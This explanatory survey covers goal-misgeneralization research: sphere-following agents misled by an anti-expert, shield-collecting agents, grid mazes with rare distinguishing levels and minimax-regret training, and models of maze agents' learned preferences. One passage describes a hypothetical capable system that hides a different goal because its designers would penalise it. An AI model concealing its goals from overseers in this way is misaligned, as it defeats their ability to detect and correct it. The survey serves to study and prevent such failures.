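The first agent comes from a DeepMind project on imitation, described in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2022). The agent moves through a simulated 3D world that contains several large coloured spheres. It has to visit them in a particular order, over and over, but doesn't know the order at the start of an episode. It gains 1 point for entering the right sphere and loses 1 point for entering a wrong one. The reverse order is equally good, so with five spheres, a random guess at the whole order is right one time in 12.

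During training, a scripted partner visited the spheres in the correct order, so the agent could earn reward by copying it. The partner disappeared and reappeared at random, which gave the agent a reason to remember the order.

Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in the worst possible order. The agent followed it and did far worse than a random policy. If the right order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, a partner that goes 1, 3, 5, 2, 4 makes a mistake at every sphere after the first, and an agent that follows it loses a point each time. The agent's network received the latest reward as an input, so it had the information needed to detect the problem.

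Bhoopchand and colleagues randomized the positions, colours and order of the spheres during training. As the agent improved, an automatic procedure also widened the range of seven other features, including the size of the world, the density of obstacles, the partner's speed and how often the partner disappeared. But the partner always visited the spheres in the correct order, so following the correct order and following the partner's order earned nearly the same reward however the spheres were arranged.

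### How the agent came to depend on its partner

Copying was not quite a perfect proxy. In one experiment, Bhoopchand and colleagues used a small, flat world with four spheres. The agent first learned to follow the partner, then to remember the order of the spheres after the partner had gone. Eventually it worked out the order by trial and error, with or without the partner, and its score kept rising. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023), the journal version of the work, explains that an agent could beat the partner because the researchers had programmed the partner to pass through the centre of each sphere, although touching a sphere is enough.

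So an agent can learn to do without its partner even if the partner never makes a mistake. Bhoopchand and colleagues were studying imitation and wanted to prevent this, so they made the worlds harder as the agent improved to keep copying worthwhile. They also trained the network to predict where the partner was, and agents without this task scored zero. The researchers intended the agent to rely on its partner, but not to follow a wrong one. They don't report how the more independent agents from the small world would have responded to an anti-expert.

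### What the agent learned from its partner

Shah and colleagues describe the learned goal as following the partner, but one of the original tests suggests that the agent had learned to visit the spheres in whatever order its partner had shown it. When the partner showed a wrong order for half an episode and then disappeared, the agent continued in that order by itself. An agent that had only learned to follow would have had nothing to do after the partner disappeared.

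Even that may be too specific, because the agent could have memorized a route through the world rather than an order of spheres. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest moving the spheres when the partner disappears, which would show which one the agent remembers.

Shah and colleagues' definition also requires that the agent could have done what its designers intended, and there is some doubt about that here. The agent could not solve the task without a partner, and it may not have been able to find the right order beside an anti-expert either, at least without further training. But it could have earned zero, a better score than it got, by staying away from the spheres, as agents trained without any partner learned to do. A lack of skill therefore doesn't explain why it kept following.

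Bhoopchand and colleagues found a possible explanation inside the network. One unit became active whenever the agent entered a sphere. Its response was weaker when the agent was alone and entered a wrong sphere, but not when the partner was there. This suggests that the partner's presence can override the information in the reward, although it is only an observation from a few episodes. The researchers didn't change the unit's activity to see whether the agent would behave differently.

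It is unknown whether another training run would produce the same failure. The 100 seeds that Shah and colleagues used with the anti-expert were for test episodes, not separately trained agents. Bhoopchand and colleagues trained agents with ten seeds to find out which parts of their method were necessary, so there is evidence that agents learn to copy in more than one training run. However, they show the response to a wrong demonstration for only one trained agent.

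### Gathering shields after the monsters are gone

The second agent moves around a two-dimensional grid and sees all of it. It gains 1 point for each apple it collects and loses 1 point each time a monster catches it. Shields earn nothing by themselves. If a monster catches the agent while it has a shield, the agent loses no points, and the monster and the shield both disappear. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters and only apples afterwards.

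Shah and colleagues trained agents in episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, then tested them in episodes of 200 steps. Agents can seldom get rid of all the monsters in 25 steps, so those trained in the shortest episodes nearly always had a use for another shield. In the test, these agents collected apples but also continued to collect many shields after the last monster had gone. Shah and colleagues' videos show an agent trained in 100-step episodes switching almost completely to apples.

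Test episodes lasted longer than training episodes, long enough for the agent to reach a situation it had rarely seen. The test levels contained no new objects or unusual arrangements.

The short episodes may have done little to penalize the habit. Suppose an agent picks up an item every 5 steps, alternating between apples and shields, and the monsters last for 30 steps. A 25-step episode ends before the monsters are gone, so the agent never collects a shield after that point. In a 200-step episode, it has time to collect 34 items after the monsters are gone, but if it keeps alternating, only 17 of them will be apples.

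Now suppose the monsters are gone by step 20 in one of every ten training episodes. In those episodes, the agent has time for one more item, and if it is equally likely to take a shield or an apple, it loses half an apple on average. Averaged over all training episodes, the loss is 0.05 apples per episode, or about 2% of the 2.5 apples it would otherwise collect. Collecting both items would then be an imperfect proxy, with only a weak training signal to correct it.

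Like the agent that collected surplus keys, the shield-gathering agent kept collecting shields after they had stopped being useful. It needed time without monsters during training, which the 100-step episodes provided. More shields or fewer apples in the training levels would not necessarily have helped. The 100-step episodes were only half as long as the test episodes, so the agent did not have to train on the full test length.

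The shield experiment is weaker evidence about how often such failures occur than the sphere experiment, which did not need to be adjusted to produce the failure. In the forum post *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, the researchers say they designed the shield game to produce this failure and had to adjust it quite a bit. In an early version, the agents ran away from the monsters instead of collecting shields, so the researchers made the monsters faster. In another, the agents moved almost at random, perhaps because the items were too close together for planning to matter.

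Shah and colleagues used ten seeds in the shield experiment but left out the best and worst runs. This makes the average less sensitive to a failed run but removes the agents that are most informative about differences between seeds. If one of the ten had learned to switch to apples, it might well have been the best in the long episodes. The results show how agents typically behaved after training on short episodes, but not whether all ten behaved that way.

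### Why a correct reward is not enough

Shah and colleagues explain both failures in the same way. Training adjusts a network's weights, θ, until the function it computes, $f_\theta$, scores well on the training data. Suppose that two settings of the weights give the same output for every input x that occurs in training:

$$f_{\theta_1}(x) = f_{\theta_2}(x).$$

Two policies that act the same way in every situation that arises in training receive the same score, even if they would act differently in other situations. A more accurate reward can't separate them, because it only scores what the agent does in the situations that arise. In the shield game, two policies may act the same way when there are monsters and differently when there are none. In the sphere game, they may differ only when the partner is wrong.

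Shah and colleagues attribute the choice between such functions to inductive bias and random effects, and acknowledge that they can't use this to predict which goal an agent will learn. Their explanation would have fitted equally well if the agents trained for 25 steps had switched to apples. Brown and Young later tried to make such predictions using more than 100 training pipelines.

The account also applies outside reinforcement learning. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) gave the language model Gopher ten examples of how to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had two unknowns, so the model always had to ask for their values before answering. When they then gave it expressions with no unknowns, it still asked at least one question, such as "What's 6?" The examples had left open whether to ask only when necessary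 or every time.

In reinforcement learning, the agent's own behaviour also affects which situations it encounters. Shah and colleagues demonstrated this with an agent that trained continuously and earned reward by chopping down trees. It learned to chop as fast as possible and wiped the trees out, although it would have earned more by leaving some to regrow. An agent that is still bad at chopping can't run out of trees, so early in training it has little reason to learn to hold back. The trees eventually grew back and continued training corrected the agent's behaviour, but the researchers point out that this could not have happened if the trees had been unable to return.

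Shah, Krakovna and colleagues apply the same reasoning to much more capable systems. They imagine one system that does what its designers intend and another that has a different goal but knows its designers would penalize it for revealing that goal. Both would behave well in training, so a correct reward would not distinguish them, and training could produce either one. The argument does not show how likely each system is, and the researchers say they would like others to investigate this.

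### Training with less reliable partners

Longer episodes largely removed the failure in the shield game, as moving the coin did when Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment. But they compared only three episode lengths, so their results are weak evidence of how much variation is needed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study that question more closely by controlling the share of distinguishing levels in training.

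The corresponding remedy for the sphere agent would be to train it with partners that are sometimes wrong. Bhoopchand and colleagues call the agent's failure unsurprising, since it had encountered only near-perfect experts. They propose adding noisy experts and experts with different objectives so that the agent learns when to rely on a partner, but they didn't test this. They found that a trained agent could follow a partner even when half of the partner's movements were random. But such a partner may still visit the spheres in the right order, so this tests how well the agent copies rather than whether it can recognize when a partner is wrong.

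In the closest experiment, from *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained agents beside an expert and corrupted the expert's information so that it would make mistakes. In one task, the agents predicted the digits of a hidden sequence, earning 1 point for each correct digit and losing 1 for each wrong one. The researchers then tested whether agents could improve over several generations when each new agent could observe the best of the previous generation.

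Agents trained with very accurate experts improved less than those trained with moderately noisy ones. Cook and colleagues think these agents relied too much on others and learned too little about solving the task themselves. Agents trained with very unreliable experts did badly because they had not learned to use what others knew. In a second task, where agents had to visit goals in a sequence, the best experts to train with were more accurate than in the first task but still imperfect.

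These results, averaged over ten seeds, support the idea that a partner's reliability affects how much an agent depends on it. They don't show that noisy experts would have protected the sphere agent, because Cook and colleagues used different agents and never tested them with a partner that was wrong throughout.

The choice of unreliable partners in training would also matter. If they all moved slowly, an agent could earn full reward by following only fast partners, and a fast anti-expert would still mislead it.

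## Grid mazes with a known share of levels that separate the goals

Langosco and colleagues showed in CoinRun that moving the coin in a few training levels can change what an agent learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied this more closely by controlling α, the share of training levels that are "distinguishing", meaning that pursuing the proxy goal earns less reward than pursuing the intended goal. They varied α from 0.00001 (one level in 100,000) to 0.1 (one in ten), and added runs with α = 0 and α = 1 for comparison.

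### Three tasks in a small grid

All three tasks take place in a 13-by-13 grid, where each square has a 25% chance of being a wall. The mouse has at most 128 steps.

- In "cheese in the corner", the cheese is in the top left corner in the ordinary levels and on a random square in the distinguishing levels. The proxy goal is to reach the corner.
- In "cheese on a dish", the cheese and a dish share a random square in the ordinary levels and have separate squares in the distinguishing levels. Only the cheese earns a reward, but touching either object ends the episode. The proxy goal is to reach the dish.
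- In "keys and chests", introduced earlier, the ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and the distinguishing levels have the reverse.

The dish task is a version of the yellow-line maze with two objects on one square instead of two features of one object. The agent receives a stack of grids of zeros and ones rather than a colour picture. The grids show where each kind of object is, so no object is too small for the agent to see.

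Abdel Sadek and colleagues used PPO to train a network much like the one in the original experiments. They trained for 400 million steps in keys and chests and 200 million in the other tasks, then tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels.

### Why training can accept the wrong goal

When levels that distinguish the goals are rare, an agent that pursues the proxy loses little reward on average, so training may end before it corrects this behavior. Theorem 1 formalizes this argument.

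The theorem applies to returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose training accepts any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. Let β be the share of distinguishing levels in the new environment, and suppose each of these levels is C-distinguishing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, training would accept some policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in the new environment and falls more than βC short of the best possible return there.

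The proof constructs this policy. In every distinguishing level, it follows one of the proxy's best policies that does badly at the intended goal. In every other level, it also follows the proxy, which costs nothing. The most it can lose in a distinguishing level is 1, so

$$\text{average loss in training} \;\le\; \alpha \cdot 1 + (1-\alpha)\cdot 0 \;=\; \alpha \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

Suppose 2% of the training levels are distinguishing. The policy loses at most 0.02 on average, so training that stops within 0.05 of the best score can end with it. If C = 0.5 and 90% of the levels in the new environment are distinguishing, the same policy loses more than 0.45 there.

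The theorem shows that a policy with the wrong goal could be accepted in training, but it doesn't establish that training will produce one. Many other policies also score within 0.05 of the best, including some that always go to the cheese, and the theorem doesn't determine which policy PPO will find. In practice, nobody sets ε. It is the gap between the best score and the score a training run ends with.

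A share of distinguishing levels above ε does not rule out the wrong goal either. If pursuing the proxy lowers the return by only 0.3 in each distinguishing level, a 10% share lowers the average return by 0.03, which is still within 0.05 of the best.

Friedl and colleagues prove their result similarly, by constructing an agent that competently pursues the other goal everywhere. Unlike theirs, Theorem 1 also covers training in which a few levels count against the proxy.

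### Thresholds under ordinary training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues first trained agents with domain randomization, the standard method, which keeps drawing new levels from a fixed mix. In each task, the agents misgeneralized when α was below some threshold.

| Task | Share of distinguishing levels needed | Seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | about 10% | 8 |
| Keys and chests | about 10% | 5 |
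| Cheese on a dish | about 1% | 3 |

These thresholds are approximate, because each share tested was about three times the one before. Below them, the agents still did well in the ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy in the distinguishing levels, so they had kept their skills but were using them to pursue the wrong goal.

The agents had many chances to learn the right goal. Each update ran 256 copies of the environment for 128 steps. If every copy received a new level each time, a run of 200 million steps included about 1.6 million levels, and at α = 1% about 16,000 of them were distinguishing. That was not enough in the corner task. Each update would have contained only two or three distinguishing levels on average, and the other 250 or so gave the agent no reason to stop going to the corner.

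In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. Langosco and colleagues didn't test any smaller share, which might also have worked. If they kept their usual 100,000 training levels, about 2,000 had randomly placed coins, far fewer than the 16,000 levels that failed to correct the agents in the corner task.

### Why the threshold differs between tasks

One possible reason is that an agent following the proxy loses more reward in some tasks than in others. A mouse that goes to the dish first ends the episode and gets nothing, but one that collects surplus keys can still open chests and loses only part of its reward. The keys task therefore needs more levels that separate the goals to produce the same average loss.

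This doesn't explain the corner task, though. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there gets no reward unless it crosses the cheese on the way, so it loses nearly as much as a mouse that goes to the dish. Yet the corner task needed about ten times the share of distinguishing levels that the dish task did.

The agents also had different amounts left to learn. In the dish task, the mouse already has to reach an object on a random square, so it only has to switch objects. In the corner task, the destination never changes in the ordinary levels, so the mouse must learn to reach any square in the grid to seek the cheese. Elliott and colleagues measured a similar difference in their simpler maze, where going to the cheese was a more complex policy than going to the corner and appeared later in training. This explanation is plausible, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues didn't test it.

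In the main experiments, the agent received six identical grids showing the dish and only one showing the cheese. The researchers added the extra copies to encourage the agent to rely on the dish, which made the failure clearer. To test how this choice affected the result, they trained agents with 1, 3, 6, 12 or 24 copies of the dish grid. With one copy, agents were fairly robust even when levels that separate the goals were rare. Additional copies made ordinary training much more likely to produce the wrong goal.

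The copies added no information and didn't affect the reward, so every policy earned as much as before. The 1% threshold therefore depends on how easily the network can use each cue, as well as on the levels. Neither 1% nor 10% would be a safe rule for another task or network.

The length of training matters too, but less. In the dish task with α = 0.1%, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing after the first 200 million steps. This fits Theorem 1, because longer training should bring an agent closer to the best possible score and so make ε smaller. At lower shares, even 1,500 million steps were not enough to correct the agents fully. (The change may have been less gradual than it looks. If three agents each switch suddenly at a different time, their average changes slowly.)

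CoinRun may have needed a smaller share of levels that separate the goals than the corner task because its failures last longer. An agent that misses the coin can stand at the wall until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. If it does this in 0.8% of levels and finishes the others in 100 steps, the failures take up about 7% of its training steps. In the grid mazes, every level gets 128 steps per update, so failures can't take up a larger share of training than of levels. The two experiments also differ in their images, levels and measures of success, so this is only one possible explanation.

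### Training for the worst case

One can train the agent on the levels it handles worst instead of waiting for rare levels to affect the average. A procedure called the adversary selects levels where the agent's regret is high, meaning its return is far below the best possible. As the agent improves on those levels, its regret falls and the adversary selects others.

The goal of this training is a policy whose worst-case regret is as small as possible. With $G^{R}(\pi;\Lambda)$ for the expected regret of policy π when levels come from a mix Λ, the objective is

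$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\Lambda}\, G^{R}(\pi;\Lambda).$$

This is called minimax expected regret. It can rank two policies differently from ordinary training, as in this invented example with 1% distinguishing levels:

| Policy | Regret in ordinary levels | Regret in distinguishing levels | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the corner | 0 | 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.8 |
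| Goes to the cheese, a little slowly | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Ordinary training favours the first policy because its average regret is lower, but minimax training favours the second because an adversary could give the first policy only levels where the cheese is away from the corner.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that a policy within ε of the best worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible return in the new environment. The agent can see the whole level, so a single policy could act optimally in every level, which makes the best worst-case regret zero. Any policy within ε of that therefore has a regret of at most ε on every mix of levels, including the mix in the new environment.

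This bound doesn't depend on α or the proxy goal, so a designer doesn't need to know what the agent might wrongly pursue. Conversely, a policy within ε of the best return on every mix is also within ε of the best worst-case regret.

The bound becomes weaker when the agent can't see the whole level. Suppose two levels look identical at first but require opposite turns, and a wrong turn loses the whole reward of 1. An agent that turns each way half the time has a regret of 0.5 in both levels, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret across the two. The agent could then have a regret of up to 0.5 in the cheese levels without raising its worst-case regret. Once an agent reaches the bound everywhere, the adversary samples only levels where the agent's regret can't fall any further, as Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) describe in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*.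 This could matter in CoinRun, where the agent sees only part of the level.

An adversary could instead select levels where the agent's return is low, but those levels may be impossible to solve. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in the corner task, for most values of α the cheese was out of reach in about 80% of the levels the adversary collected, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. The agents performed badly even in the ordinary levels. Selecting levels by regret does not favor impossible ones, because they have zero regret: no policy could do better there.

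### How the adversary finds levels

The first method of this kind used two agents to estimate regret. As *PACE* (2026) describes it, a generator builds levels for a "protagonist" and an "antagonist", and regret is the difference between their returns. The generator seeks levels where the antagonist succeeds and the protagonist fails, so these levels are hard but solvable.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two later methods that store levels instead of training an antagonist. The simpler one is a form of prioritized level replay (PLR), which works as follows:

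1. It draws new levels from the ordinary training mix, lets the agent play them without learning, and estimates its regret in each.
2. It keeps the levels with the highest estimates in a buffer of 4,096.
3. It regularly draws levels from the buffer, trains the agent on them and updates the estimates.

PLR tests an average of two batches of new levels for every batch it trains on. It can replay a rare level many times, but it has to find the level first. With α = 0.00001, it would find only about 30 distinguishing levels in a run of 200 million training steps.

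The second method, ACCEL, also edits the levels it has just used for training and keeps the edited versions with high estimated regret, which *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) describes as exploring the neighbourhood of high-regret levels. In the main experiments, each edit made 12 small changes, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting square. The edits never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but if ACCEL found one level with the cheese away from the corner, it could make many variants of it.

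Both methods need to estimate regret, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two ways of doing so. The practical estimate is the highest return the agent has ever had in the level minus its current average return. The other, which they call an oracle, calculates the best possible return exactly. This is possible only because the mazes are small enough to solve. The oracle therefore shows what better estimates could achieve, but a designer could not use it in most environments.

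### Where minimax training helped

In the corner task, every combination of method and estimate prevented the failure at α = 1%, where ordinary training still produced it. Some combinations also prevented it at much lower shares. ACCEL with the oracle was robust in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000. PLR with the practical estimate was the least robust overall.

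In most cases, the adversary chose distinguishing levels much more often than they appeared in the ordinary mix, consistent with Theorem 2. This gave the agents an incentive to pursue the intended goal. In the dish task, most of the minimax methods performed better after 200 million steps than ordinary training did after 1,500 million. Each run took about twice as long as ordinary training with the same number of steps, because the agent also had to play levels it wasn't learning from.

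The adversary could also use distinguishing levels that were less varied than those in the test. In one experiment, the misplaced cheese was always within a square region around the top left corner. With α between 0.03% and 1%, ordinary training led to low returns in the full test whatever the size of the region. The minimax methods increased the share of these restricted levels and in some cases prevented the failure. Most settings in this experiment had only one seed.

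When the original mix contained no distinguishing levels (α = 0), the main methods had none to amplify. Agents still learned the intended goal in a variant of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese to any square. Those edits created distinguishing levels, so the result isn't evidence that minimax training works without them. But a designer might not need to include such levels in the original mix if the editing tool can create them.

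Minimax training also left some agents with "blind spots". When Abdel Sadek and colleagues put the cheese on 122 different squares of the same maze, these agents reached it in most positions but did much worse in others. Theorem 2 rules out large blind spots in a policy whose worst-case regret is close to the best possible, so training had not fully reached its objective.

### Where poor regret estimates defeated it

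In keys and chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than ordinary training. The adversary didn't increase the share of distinguishing levels, even though agents made their worst mistakes on those levels.

The regret estimate fails when an agent makes the same mistake every time. Suppose the best possible return in a level with 10 keys and 3 chests is 2.86, but the agent always collects surplus keys first and gets 1.80. Its true regret is 1.06, but if it has never done better in that level, its estimated regret is zero because its highest return is also 1.80. If the agent once got 2.89 in an ordinary level and now averages 2.70, its estimated regret there is 0.19. The adversary therefore keeps the ordinary level and discards the more useful one.

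In the corner task, a mouse that ignores the cheese may run into it once by accident. That one success shows how much reward was available, which raises the estimated regret. But a high return in the key levels requires opening three scarce chests quickly, which seldom happens by accident. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL suffered more than PLR because it is more flexible, which allowed biased estimates to mislead it more.

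Poor regret estimates are a general problem for these methods. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that exact regret usually cannot be computed because the optimal policy for each level is unknown. An adversary may then select levels where the agent does badly by chance and overlook informative ones. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) proposes an estimate that averages over the states of an episode instead of using only the first, and reports better results, including with replay methods. A natural next step would be to test whether it finds the levels with surplus keys.

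Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect minimax training to become more useful as AI systems grow more capable, because a more capable adversary should be better at finding rare high-regret levels. The keys-and-chests result is a reason for caution, because the more powerful search made things worse until it had a reliable estimate.

### Reaching and rewarding the right levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that once the adversary has found levels that distinguish the goals, a designer can train an agent in them. This is reasonable in a simulator, where the cheese is easy to move. They suggest that if no situation available before deployment distinguishes the goals, other approaches may be necessary, such as having the agent ask an expert for help, which Trinh and colleagues tested.

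They also assume that the reward is correct in those levels. This assumption holds in the corner task, where the mouse gets its reward for reaching the cheese wherever the cheese is. In the yellow-line maze, an adversary could find a level where lines and yellow objects conflict, but the designer would still have to decide which to reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in unusual cases like these, and propose treating the intended goal as uncertain there.

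### What the averages say about seeds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues plot the mean for each setting with a band of one standard error, but not the result for each seed.

These averages are most informative far from the threshold. If the mean return is close to the highest possible, no agent can have done very badly, and if it is close to zero, none can have done very well. Near the threshold, an intermediate average could mean that every agent sometimes seeks the cheese or that some agents always do and others never do.

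The width of the band helps to separate these cases. Suppose four of eight agents have a return of 0.8 and the other four have 0. The mean is 0.4 and the standard error is 0.15. If all eight had a return of 0.4, the mean would be the same but the standard error would be zero. A single exception is harder to recognize, because seven agents at 0.8 and one at 0 give a mean of 0.7 and a standard error of 0.1, and a moderate spread across all eight could give similar values.

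Each map of cheese positions shows a single agent, trained with the first of the eight seeds for that setting. With a larger share of distinguishing levels or a better method, that agent generally reached the cheese in more positions. At least some of the middling results therefore came from agents that sought the cheese in only some places. The maps don't show whether the other seven agents had the same gaps.

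When distinguishing levels are very rare, the seed also affects how many of them the agent sees and when. At α = 0.00001, an ordinary run would include about 16 on average, but one run might easily have 12 and another 20. Differences between agents could then come from the levels they received as well as from their initial weights.

The dish task would allow a cleaner test of how the seed affects which object an agent prefers. With one grid for the cheese, one for the dish and no distinguishing levels, neither the reward nor the observations would favour either object. Any consistent preference in a single agent would have to come from its initial weights or from chance events in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the single-grid version only with α between 0.03% and 1%, where the reward already favoured the cheese slightly.

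Such a test would need relatively little compute. An ordinary run in this task takes about 40 minutes on one graphics processor, so 100 seeds would take about 67 hours, compared with 1,200 hours for the main experiments. *jaxgmg*, a public code library for studying goal misgeneralization, includes all three tasks. On a laptop, it can simulate the corner task at about 3.2 million steps per second with grids of zeros and ones, but only about 50,000 with colour images.

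## Maze agents trained on coloured shapes in one or two stages

In the experiments so far, each agent learned only one task. Brown and Young trained maze agents on one task or on two in sequence, then asked whether an agent's training history predicts which unfamiliar objects it will pursue.

The maze is an 8-by-8 grid in which each cell has a 20% chance of being a wall. The agent has to reach an object placed in a random free cell. The object is black, red or blue, and its shape is a cross, plus, diamond or ring. In single-stage training, the rewarded object is always the same, such as a red cross. In two-stage training, the same network then learns to reach another object, such as a blue ring. Some training mazes also contain a distractor, an object that isn't the goal.

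As in the yellow-line maze, an agent trained with a single object, such as a red cross, could learn to seek its colour, its shape or any object at all. Adding a distractor removes some of this ambiguity. If the maze also contains a red ring, for example, an agent that goes to anything red will sometimes reach the ring first and at least lose time.

Brown and Young trained 298 agents with PPO and tested each one in mazes with two objects. The tests added one new colour (green) and two new shapes (a circle and a hollow diamond). The resulting four colours and six shapes make 24 objects, which form 276 possible pairs.

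### From choices to scores

Each test ends with the agent reaching one object, the other object or neither. Brown and Young turned these results into Elo scores, which chess organizations use to rank players. If objects A and B have scores $V_A$ and $V_B$, the agent should choose A over B with probability

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}.$$

The researchers treated "neither" as a third competitor and gave it a score of zero. Suppose an agent reaches A in 60% of mazes, B in 20% and neither in 20%. It reaches A three times as often as B, which corresponds to a difference of about 191 points. It reaches B as often as it reaches neither, so B scores 0 and A scores about 191. A negative score means that the agent usually fails to reach the object when it has no better option.

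To check whether one number per object is enough to predict an agent's preferences, Brown and Young calculated each agent's scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. On average across agents, the predictions were correct for 89.73% of the held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. They left out near-ties, where the agent's preference was below 10 percentage points.

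Training gave the agents no reason to be this consistent. An agent trained without distractors had never been in a maze with two objects. If an agent preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores could match all three choices. The high accuracy therefore means that such cycles can't be very common, and that most agents' choices come close to a single ranking of all 24 objects.

However, an agent's choices will form a ranking automatically if its network responds more strongly to some patterns of pixels than to others and the agent moves towards whatever produces the strongest response. The missing 10% doesn't have to come from cycles, since chance in the test mazes also causes errors. The result covers only one trained agent, so it doesn't show whether another seed would produce the same ranking.

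### Shape, colour and earlier goals

Brown and Young measured how much an agent values a single feature by averaging the scores of all objects with that feature. Agents generally valued the shape they had trained on more than the colour. This preference was strongest for crosses. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects.

Diamonds were an exception, as an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black was the weakest colour, probably because the walls were also black, and agents trained on black objects relied on shape instead.

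Agents retained goals from the first stage. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly valued blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. Brown and Young found the same pattern when they compared two-stage agents with others whose training differed in only one feature.

When the objects in the two stages shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red highly, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. The order of the stages therefore mattered when the objects shared a feature, but Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the objects shared none.

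The training curves suggest why. An agent's reward usually dropped when the goal changed, then recovered quickly. In some runs it didn't drop at all, because the new object had a feature that the agent was already pursuing. An agent that goes to anything red will reach a red cross without learning what a cross is. This is similar to an effect that psychologists call blocking, in which an animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a sound that is later added to the light.

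### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young wanted to predict these preferences from a description of the training alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with 10 numbers and simulates how training would change them. It works as follows:

1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten entries, one for each colour and shape. A red cross has a 1 for red, a 1 for cross and 0 everywhere else.
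2. Give the simulated agent ten adjustable numbers, w, and calculate the value of an object as $v = \phi \cdot S w$. The saliency matrix S determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much learning about one feature affects another.
3. Convert the value into the probability that the agent reaches the object, $\Pi = e^{v}/(1+e^{v})$. The 1 in the denominator stands for reaching nothing, which has a value of zero.
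4. Adjust w in small steps to increase $\Pi + \tau h(\Pi)$. The function h is the entropy of the choice, which is highest when Π is one half, and τ sets how much it counts.
5. For two-stage training, repeat the fourth step with the new object, starting from the w that the first stage produced.

Without the entropy term, the value of the goal would keep rising forever. With it, each step changes w in proportion to

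$$(1-\tau v)\,\Pi(1-\Pi)\,S^{T}\phi,$$

so learning stops when v reaches 1/τ. The direction of the change is always $S^{T}\phi$, which means that only the length of the step depends on how much the agent has already learned. (A distractor adds a second direction, which the formulas here leave out.)

If w starts at zero and the agent trains on φ until learning stops, the value of any other object φ′ is

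$$v(\phi') = \frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\phi' \cdot S S^{T}\phi}{\lVert S^{T}\phi\rVert^{2}}.$$

The fraction measures how similar the two objects are, with more weight on salient features. For the trained object itself, it equals 1.

For example, suppose every shape has salience 2, every colour has salience 1, and different features don't influence each other. After training on a red cross, the denominator is 2² + 1² = 5. A blue cross shares only the shape, so it gets 4/5 of the trained value. A red ring shares only the colour, so it gets 1/5. The blue cross has four times the value of the red ring, although shape is only twice as salient as colour, because salience affects both how fast the agent learns about a feature and how much that learning changes the object's value.

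If τ is 0.5, the red cross has a value of 2, the blue cross 1.6 and the red ring 0.4. In a maze with the blue cross and the red ring, the model predicts that the agent will reach the cross 67% of the time, the ring 20% and neither 13%.

The same numbers reproduce what Brown and Young observed in two-stage training:

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.40 | 1.60 | 0 |
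| Red ring, then red cross | 0.72 | 1.28 | 1.60 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 0.72 | 1.60 | 1.28 |
| Blue ring, then red cross | 0.40 | 1.60 | 1.60 |

An agent trained first on the red ring already gives the red cross a value of 0.4 when the second stage begins, because both are red. The second stage adds only the remaining 1.6, so the cross shape gains 1.28 instead of the 1.6 it would gain without the first stage, and red becomes more valuable. The ring keeps its value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. If the first object is a blue ring, the red cross starts at zero and the agent learns about it as if there had been no first stage.

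### How well the predictions work

Brown and Young fitted 57 numbers, which make up S, τ and the common starting value of w, to the choices of all 298 agents, covering about 82,000 combinations of agent and test pair. In the fitted model, cross has a strength of 8.9, ring and plus 6.1 each, blue 4.8, red 4.5, diamond 3.5 and black 1.6. (These are the diagonal entries of $SS^{T}$, which correspond to the 4 and 1 in the example.) Red is stronger than diamond, which matches the exception for the red-diamond agent. Red's strength also helps to explain why that agent learned so little about crosses, because red already accounted for a large part of what it valued.

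The starting value is negative, so the simulated agent is unlikely to reach any object before training. This fits the finding that trained agents did not pursue most test objects but pursued more of them after training on a wider range of features.

The researchers compared the model with simpler versions to find out which parts of it matter. The loss below measures how far the predicted chances of the three outcomes are from the observed ones, so lower is better.

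| Basis of the prediction | Loss |
|---|---|
| Equal chances for all three outcomes | 0.368 |
| Only the last training stage | 0.204 |
| Both stages, with no influence between different features | 0.177 |
| Both stages, with their order ignored | 0.153 |
| Full model | 0.151 |
| Separate scores fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.092 |

Leaving out the first stage makes the model's predictions much worse, which is strong evidence that early goals persist. Ignoring the order of the stages barely affects the predictions. Brown and Young conclude that order explains only a small part of the differences between agents, and that their model may not fully capture its effect. Order matters somewhat more in a harder test, where they fitted the model to single-stage agents and used it to predict two-stage agents. The loss was 0.185 when the model included order and 0.202 when it did not.

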